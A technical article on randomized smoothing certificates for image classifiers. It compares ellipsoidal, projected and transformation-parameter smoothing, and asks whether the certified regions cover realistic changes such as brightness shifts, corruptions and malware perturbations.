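| Dataset | Diagonal Σ | Correlated within patches | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 kB | 2.4 MB | 38 MB |
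| ImageNet | 0.6 MB | 116 MB | 91 GB |

A full covariance matrix for one CIFAR-10 image takes 38 megabytes, so storing one for each of the 10,000 test images would take 377 gigabytes. The matrix for a single ImageNet query would need more memory than most GPUs have. Storing only half of each matrix, which is possible because they are symmetric, halves these figures but hardly helps.

Hong and colleagues, who use diagonal noise for this reason, mention low-rank, block-diagonal and sparse matrices as possible compromises but test none of them. The patches in the table are an example of a block-diagonal matrix. A low-rank matrix has no inverse, but its sum with an isotropic matrix does, as in the brightness example, where one extra direction was enough. RANCER's Hessian would suit this structure well. Storing at most nine curved directions and one noise level for all other directions would take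 about 110 kilobytes per CIFAR-10 image.

Tilting the noise adds almost no overhead if every input gets the same tilted noise, because one matrix then works for all queries and the certificate does not require storing them.

### Projected smoothing

Pfrommer and colleagues choose their directions once, from the training images. They compute the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and make the first p the columns of a matrix U. For each input x, the classifier computes the p numbers Uᵀx, adds isotropic Gaussian noise to them, multiplies by U to turn the result back into an image, and passes this image to the network. They then fine-tune the network to handle the slightly blurred reconstructions.

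If the ordinary theorem certifies a radius R in the p-dimensional space, the prediction is constant for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

Projecting the perturbed image x + δ gives Uᵀx + Uᵀδ, so only Uᵀδ reaches the part of the system that adds noise. The resulting certified region is a cylinder that contains the ordinary L2 ball of radius R, because a projection never lengthens a vector.

Projection is the limiting case of the tilted ellipsoid. Noise parallel to the linear classifier's boundary had no effect because the classifier's output didn't depend on those directions. Projection makes any network's output independent of the discarded directions, so the noise there could be arbitrarily strong without affecting p_A. The ordinary certificate holds because U is the same for every input, and for CIFAR-10 with p = 450, U takes 5.5 megabytes. However, accuracy falls from 87.8% with ordinary smoothing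 to 85.8% with projection.

### The bound on the cylinder's volume

Pfrommer and colleagues shift the colour values so that the valid images fill a cube of side 1 centred on zero, then bound the volume of the part of the cylinder that lies inside this cube.

1. A theorem by Vaaler states that any flat slice through the centre of this cube has a volume of at least 1 in its own dimension.
2. The slice that contains x and all the discarded directions usually misses the centre. Let t be the smallest possible value of the largest absolute entry among points in the slice. A smaller cube of side 1 − 2t fits around the point that attains it, and the slice passes through that cube's centre.
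3. Shrinking the cube by a further 2R leaves room to add any retained perturbation of length up to R without leaving the valid range.
4. The retained and discarded directions are perpendicular, so the volumes multiply.

The result is

V ≥ π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1) · R^p · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p).

The bound is largest at R = p(1 − 2t)/(2d). Pfrommer and colleagues give 0.4 as a typical t for natural images. With p = 450 and d = 3,072, the best radius is then 0.015, compared with 0.073 at t = 0. The bound at that radius is about 10^−3160, close to their reported median of 10^−3175.

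Finding t requires solving a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The program for ImageNet didn't fit in memory, so there are no ImageNet results. Checking whether a given perturbation is certified takes only one multiplication by Uᵀ, which is easy at any image size.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, 150 components were enough for 91.4% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for ordinary smoothing. The median volume rose from 10^−4280 to 10^−1578, which increases the radius of the equal-volume ball from 0.54 to about 4.1. The gain is larger than on CIFAR-10 because SVHN images are easier to compress. The choice of directions matters too. On CIFAR-10, projecting onto 1,500 random directions generally gave worse certificates than projecting onto 450 principal components.

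### Attacks in the discarded directions

A large certified volume in the discarded directions is useful only if changes in those directions can cause misclassification, and Pfrommer and colleagues argue that they can. Natural images lie close to a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the data manifold, and changes along the low-variance components are nearly perpendicular to it. A robust classifier should ignore small changes like these.

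In one experiment, an undefended network, trained with some noise but without projection or smoothing, was attacked on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attack followed the gradient of the loss but could change each image only along the principal components beyond the first 620, which hold the last 1% of the variance. It succeeded about as often as an unrestricted attack limited to a quarter of the change in each colour value, and much more often than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognize the altered images. The network therefore responds to directions in which natural images hardly vary.

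A further experiment compared ordinary and projected smoothing on 500 images. It limited how much each attack could change any colour value, and also limited the L2 length of the attack's component in the high-variance directions. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Length of the high-variance part | Ordinary smoothing, limit 8/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Ordinary, 32/255 | Projected smoothing, all three limits |
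|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 71 | 59 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 50 | 39 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 34 | 28 | 20 | 35 |

Ordinary smoothing loses up to 17 points as the low-variance part grows, while projected smoothing is unaffected, as the theorem guarantees. A change of 32/255 in every colour value has an L2 length of about 7, far larger than any radius that ordinary smoothing certifies on CIFAR-10. The cylinder covers this change if it lies in the discarded directions.

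The experiment's design favours projection because the attacks use the directions that the method removes. The comparison is fairest at the smallest limit, 8/255, where projection's advantage is 1 to 4 points. Against an attacker who stays within the retained directions, projected smoothing has only its ordinary radius, about the same as without projection.

The low-variance directions that projected smoothing discards contain plenty of information about the class, although Pfrommer and colleagues describe them as contributing nothing to accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) removed the first 512 principal components from CIFAR-10, leaving about 2% of the variance, and a standard network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. Projected smoothing loses only two points without the low-variance directions because the retained components contain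 enough of the same information. A network trained on whole images probably learns to use the low-variance directions too, which may also explain why undefended networks are so easy to attack there.

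## Do the larger regions cover perturbations that occur in practice?

Pfrommer and colleagues designed their attacks around the directions that projection discards. Changes that occur in practice, such as a longer exposure or a patch of fog, have their own directions, and a certificate guarantees the prediction only if its region contains the change. Subtracting the original image from the changed one gives the perturbation δ, and the ellipsoid covers it only if

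δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r².

Certification has already fixed Σ and estimated r, so this test needs no further noise samples. A perturbation that fails the test may still leave the prediction unchanged, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

### A uniform change in brightness

Suppose every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image rises by b and none exceeds 1. All 3,072 entries of δ then equal b, so its L2 length is b√d, or about 55b. A ball of radius 0.5 covers this shift only up to b = 0.009, which is 2.3 grey levels (steps of 1/255). For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 entries, the same ball covers a shift of only a third of a grey level, less than an ordinary image file can record.

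With a diagonal Σ, the scaled length of the shift is b·√(Σ_i 1/σ_i²), so the ellipsoid covers it up to

b = r/√(Σ_i 1/σ_i²).

This is the typical extent divided by √d. The typical extent never exceeds the proxy radius R̃, so

b ≤ R̃/√d,

with equality only if all the σ_i are equal. Among diagonal ellipsoids of a given volume, the ball therefore covers the largest uniform brightness shift.

On CIFAR-10, the best average proxy radius that Eiras and colleagues report for ANCER is 1.772, which allows an average shift of at most 0.032, or about 8 grey levels. Their average enclosed radius of 1.449 guarantees at least 6.7 grey levels. These averages combine several networks, and the best single network trained with noise covers about 5 grey levels. On ImageNet, the average proxy radius of 1.981 allows at most 1.3 grey levels. Moving a lamp or changing the exposure can easily alter a photograph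 by more than that.

Diagonal noise does better when a change affects only part of the image. The table compares an ellipsoid in which half of the σ_i are 0.25 and half are 1 with the ball of equal volume, both at a margin of 2.33. Each entry is the largest shift covered, measured in grey levels.

| Part of a CIFAR-10 image that changes | Ellipsoid | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 3.7 | 5.4 |
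| Quieter half | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Noisier half | 15.2 | 7.6 |

ANCER tends to put its strongest noise on the background. If the noisier half is the background, the ellipsoid covers changes to the background twice as large as the ball does, but changes to the object only half as large.

### The same limit for L∞ attacks

An attacker with an L∞ limit of t can change each colour value by up to t in either direction. The scaled length under a diagonal Σ depends only on the squares of the perturbation's entries, so it is the same for every pattern of +t and −t. The ellipsoid therefore covers all L∞ attacks of size t exactly when it covers a brightness shift of t, and in both cases t can be at most R̃/√d.

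Experiments often limit perturbations to an L∞ norm of 8/255. A region that covers all of these perturbations must have a proxy radius of at least 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Because sampling limits the margin to about 3.8, a radius of 12.2 requires noise with a geometric mean σ_i of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

The limit t ≤ R̃/√d also holds when the ellipsoid is tilted. Averaging δᵀΣ⁻¹δ over all patterns of +t and −t cancels the terms that involve two different pixels and leaves t² times the sum of the reciprocals of Σ's eigenvalues. At least one pattern reaches that average, and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means then gives the limit for any covariance matrix.

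Hong and colleagues report that UCAN's per-image Gaussian noise certifies 81% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ limit of 2/255, 70% at 8/255 and 48% at 16/255. For isotropic noise, they list 58% at 2/255 and 25% at 8/255. Multiplying the three limits by √d gives L2 radii of 0.43, 1.74 and 3.48. UCAN certifies 81% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 70% at 1.75. Its published L2 results stop at 2.25, but its L1 results for Gaussian noise use the same radius formula and give 47% at 3.5. The L∞ results therefore appear to be essentially the L2 results with the radii divided by √d. Like all of UCAN's per-image results, they describe frozen classifiers.

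Their formula, r·min σ_i/√d, underestimates the L∞ radius when the σ_i differ. The exact radius is r/√(Σ_i 1/σ_i²), which is 37% larger for the ellipsoid in the table.

### Stretching the noise along the brightness direction

A brightness shift has the same direction in every image, so a shared random number added to every colour value stretches the ellipsoid along it. If this number has standard deviation τ and the independent noise has standard deviation s, the ellipsoid covers brightness shifts up to

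b = r·√(τ² + s²/d).

With s = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and a margin of 2.33, the limit is 0.234, or 60 grey levels. Without the shared number, it is 5.4 grey levels. The proxy radius rises by less than 0.1%, so this elevenfold gain against a common change would hardly show up in a comparison by volume.

The ellipsoid also covers combinations, such as a brightness shift of 38 grey levels together with any perpendicular perturbation of L2 length up to 0.89. However, the margin will fall if the network can't recognize images under random brightness changes. ANCER and UCAN use diagonal noise, so they cannot produce this shape. Projected smoothing probably doesn't help with brightness either, because photographs differ a lot in overall brightness and the projection keeps the directions in which they differ most.

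The direction of other common changes depends on the image. Raising the contrast by 40% can mean multiplying every colour value by 1.4, so the perturbation is 0.4 times the image. If the root mean square of the colour values is 0.5, the perturbation's length is about 11. The ellipsoid for a fixed Σ cannot be long in the direction of every image without being long in nearly all directions.

### Choosing the shape from the threat

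To argue for ellipsoids, Eiras and colleagues show several CIFAR-10 images, each beside a slightly altered copy that looks practically identical but lies outside the best isotropic ball and inside ANCER's ellipsoid. A region meant to guarantee stability under imperceptible changes should include such copies. But the pictures don't show how many imperceptible changes lie outside both regions, as a brightness shift of ten grey levels usually does. They also don't show that the isotropic classifier misclassifies any of the altered copies.

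The case for anisotropic regions is stronger when features have different scales and some are harder to alter than others, because an L2 ball allows the same maximum change in every feature. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) studied malware, credit applications and spam accounts in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*. An Android program that tracks people needs permission to read the phone's location, so its author cannot remove that permission without disabling the program. A credit applicant's age and number of dependents are correlated, so changing one without the other can look suspicious.

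One approach replaces the ball with the set of δ for which ‖Ωδ‖ is at most a chosen limit, where Ω is a matrix that encodes knowledge about the features. One version limits the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀC⁻¹δ), where C is the covariance of the data. This allows larger changes in combinations of features that naturally vary a lot. Another version allows changes only in the features that an attacker can alter. Smoothing could add noise only to those features. The ellipsoid would then have zero width along the other features, which does no harm if no attack can change them.

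Tests with real files support these shapes. An ordinary malware-detection network resisted only 11.1% of attacks by EvadeML, a program that adds, removes and swaps objects inside PDF files. Training on uniform perturbations raised this to 87.4%, and training on perturbations shaped by the covariance of harmless files raised it to 92.9%. For Windows malware, the tested attacks changed only three groups of features. Perturbations shaped by the covariance of harmless files usually gave almost as much protection as a mask that an expert had designed for those groups. All of these results come from attacks on trained networks, without certificates.

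Erdemir and colleagues computed smoothing certificates for the spam data, which have 31 features per account. The table gives the percentage of spam accounts they certified against perturbations with an average L2 length of 2.8.

| Shape of training perturbations | Isotropic noise | Covariance of all accounts | Covariance of legitimate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 51.0 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
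| From legitimate accounts | 61.8 | 85.3 | 90.1 |

Each column certifies a different region, so the rise from left to right does not mean that the network withstands more of the same attacks. The two rows within a column can be compared fairly, and the shaped training helps even with isotropic noise.

The underlying theorem is valid but weaker than the ellipsoid theorem. It calculates the margin from the χ distribution, the distribution of a standard noise vector's length. With 31 features and p_A = 0.99, it certifies a scaled length of 1.72, whereas the ellipsoid theorem certifies 2.33. If the code follows the printed theorem, using the exact margin could only raise the percentages.

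An ellipsoid chosen to fit the threat model can differ sharply from one chosen for its volume. Suppose one unit of effort lets an attacker change feature i by a_i, and the total effort is the L2 norm of the efforts on each feature. A diagonal ellipsoid then covers every attack with a total effort of up to r·min(σ_i/a_i), which is the enclosed-ball formula in units of effort. The table applies this formula to the linear classifier with w = (1, 4) and m = 1.

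| Noise | Effort covered if feature 1 is four times easier to change | If feature 2 is four times easier |
|---|---|---|
| σ₁ = σ₂ | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| σ₁ = 4σ₂ (largest area) | 0.177 | 0.044 |
| σ₂ = 4σ₁ | 0.016 | 0.062 |

For a linear classifier, the best σ_i are proportional to the a_i. The shape with the largest area nearly triples the protection if the classifier hardly uses the feature that the attacker can easily change, but it is worse than isotropic noise if that feature is the important one. Erdemir and colleagues' weighted versions allow larger changes in features that matter more for the prediction, which is the reverse of what maximizing volume does.

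### What an attacker can do with the shortest axis

The main objection to judging certified regions by volume is that an attacker limited only by L2 length can perturb the input along the ellipsoid's shortest axis, however long the other axes are. Supporters of the volume measure can reply that nothing is lost when the ellipsoid contains the isotropic ball, as ANCER's usually does on ImageNet, and that few real attackers face a limit on L2 length. These replies address the concern that a longer region does harm, but they don't show that the extra length is useful.

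ANCER extends the certified region in directions where the network's votes stay stable under stronger noise. Attacks in those directions might have failed anyway, and the search does not account for what attackers can do or what cameras produce. Pfrommer and colleagues' attacks fooled an undefended network in directions where natural images hardly vary, so certifying such directions has some value, which partly supports using volume as a measure. Accidental changes are also not chosen to exploit the region's shortest axis, so an average over directions is more relevant to accidents than to attacks. But fog or brighter lighting does not change an image in a random direction, and the brightness example shows that volume can be a very poor predictor of whether a region covers a particular change.

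A classifier can also be too stable. If a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into something people would read as an 8, the classifier should change its answer, but the unchanged answer still counts as a success under the certificate. A network that is insensitive to a feature it should use therefore gets a longer certified region.

I would therefore give most weight to regions whose shape is based on a stated threat. Extra volume found by searching the model may also be useful, but its value is unknown.

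### Evidence from natural corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a standard test set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, with 15 types of corruption such as blur, fog and noise at several severities. No one appears to have published a test of an anisotropic certificate on it.

The closest evidence is for isotropic smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that the average certified radius fell by up to 56% on low- and mid-frequency corruptions, which alter broad areas more than fine detail. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 similar, uncorrupted photographs. With σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing certified 39% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 but only 24% of the new ones.

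Both studies measured regions around the unfamiliar images themselves. Those measurements don't show whether the region around a clean image contains its corrupted copy. CIFAR-10-C supplies both images, so testing this would take little work. Even without that test, we know that an ellipsoid with a diagonal Σ and a proxy radius of 1.772 cannot cover a change spread evenly over the picture once the root mean square change exceeds about 8 grey levels. It could cover larger changes if they are concentrated in the background, but only measurements would show how often it does.

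Even a good result would be hard to use with per-image noise, because a camera in fog captures only the foggy photograph, and ANCER's memory contains no clean version to compare it with.

### Adding noise to the transformation

If the threat is a known transformation, such as a change in brightness or contrast, smoothing can randomize the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels, as Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues did. For brightness, the system draws random shifts from a Gaussian with standard deviation κ, applies each to the whole image, and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. The ordinary theorem in one dimension then covers every shift smaller than κ times the margin. The stretched ellipsoid shrinks to this same range of shifts as the independent pixel noise goes to zero.

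The approach also solves the problem with contrast. A random contrast change alters each image in a direction that depends on the image, but the contrast parameter has the same distribution for every input, so the method adapts to the image without the soundness problem of per-image noise.

This works only if the transformation is resolvable, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once with some other parameter. Two brightness shifts add up to a single shift, and two contrast changes multiply into a single change. Rotations of a pixel image are not exactly resolvable, because rotating requires interpolation, which estimates values between the original pixels. Turning an image by 10 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it once by 20 degrees, so a certificate for rotation must also bound the interpolation error.

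Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, extended parameter smoothing to combinations of resolvable transformations. Their method works as follows.

1. Fine-tune the network on images with random transformations of the kind that it will face.
2. Estimate how fast any smoothed classifier's output could change as the transformation parameters change. To do this, draw transformed samples, sort them by how much each would contribute to the change, and give the class to those that contribute most. This is a numerical version of the half-space argument.
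3. Add up these rates along a path from the unchanged image to the parameters of interest. This has to be done only once for each network and transformation.
4. For each new image, classify 1,000 randomly transformed copies and compute a lower bound on the probability of the leading class. The certificate holds if the accumulated change is too small to bring that probability down to one half.

The next table shows the percentage of 500 ImageNet images that a ResNet50 classified correctly with a certificate for the entire range. TSS is Li and colleagues' method, and its figures come from Korzh and colleagues. A dash means they reported no figure.

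| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69 | 68 |
| Contrast | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 4 | 59 | 59 |
| Translation | ±56 pixels | 49 | 28 |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, ±0.4 | 62 | 59 |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46 | 2 |
| Contrast and translation | 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 9 | – |
| Translation, blur, brightness and contrast | ±3 pixels, 1 to 3, ±0.1, 0.95 to 1.05 | 20 | – |

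On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a brightness shift of 0.4 is 102 grey levels and has an L2 length of 155, nearly 80 times ANCER's average proxy radius on ImageNet. The result also suggests that a network can learn to tolerate strong brightness noise, as the stretched ellipsoid would require.

All the brightness-shifted versions of an image lie on a single line in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so the certified region has no volume, and changing one pixel moves the image outside it. A certificate for brightness therefore gives no formal guarantee against ordinary adversarial perturbations, or for a photograph that is both brighter and slightly noisier.

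Combined transformations can also be difficult to certify. Korzh and colleagues explain that when wide contrast changes are combined with translation, the correct class gets less than half of the votes on many images, so their method cannot certify them. Their estimates of how fast the output can change are another weakness, because they come from finite samples and interpolation between grid points. The 0.1% error rate for the vote does not cover errors in those estimates.

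How software applies a transformation can also matter. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) certified CIFAR-10 classifiers against gamma correction, which raises every colour value to a power γ. In its idealized setting, 81% of images had a certificate for γ from 0.154 to 2.44. In its realistic setting, 13% had one for the much smaller range from 0.71 to 1.33. The realistic setting adds a second kind of noise, probably to account for rounding when software stores the altered image. Part of the drop may come from using 40 random values of γ instead of 1,000. Allowing an error rate of 1% instead of 0.1% raised the share of certified images in the realistic setting from 13% to 20%.

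*GSmooth* (2022) tested a related method, which certifies semantic transformations, directly on CIFAR-10-C and improved accuracy on most of the corruption types it tested. The measured accuracy doesn't show that certified regions cover these corruptions, because a model can classify a corrupted image correctly without a certificate that covers it.

A company may care more about accuracy across all its images than about a guarantee for each one. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds a model's accuracy over a whole dataset after shifts in colour, hue, or brightness and saturation. The bound depends on the average size of the shift, and the procedure needs only one random sample per image.

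Many realistic changes have no simple formula, so some researchers use another model to define them. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes in colour, style, texture or background, and certifies intervals along each. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) flips each of ten yes-or-no concepts with a fixed probability, generates an image from the result, and certifies how many further flips leave the prediction unchanged. With a 5% chance of flipping each concept, the smoothed predictions matched the reference label on nearly every image. At 30%, they matched on only 12.5% of images for one classifier and 9% for the other. These certificates cover changes closer to those people can name, but only as the other model represents them. A real change in background or style may look different, and *Semantic Robustness Certification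 for Vision-Language Models* checks the match partly by visual inspection because there is no standard way to measure it.
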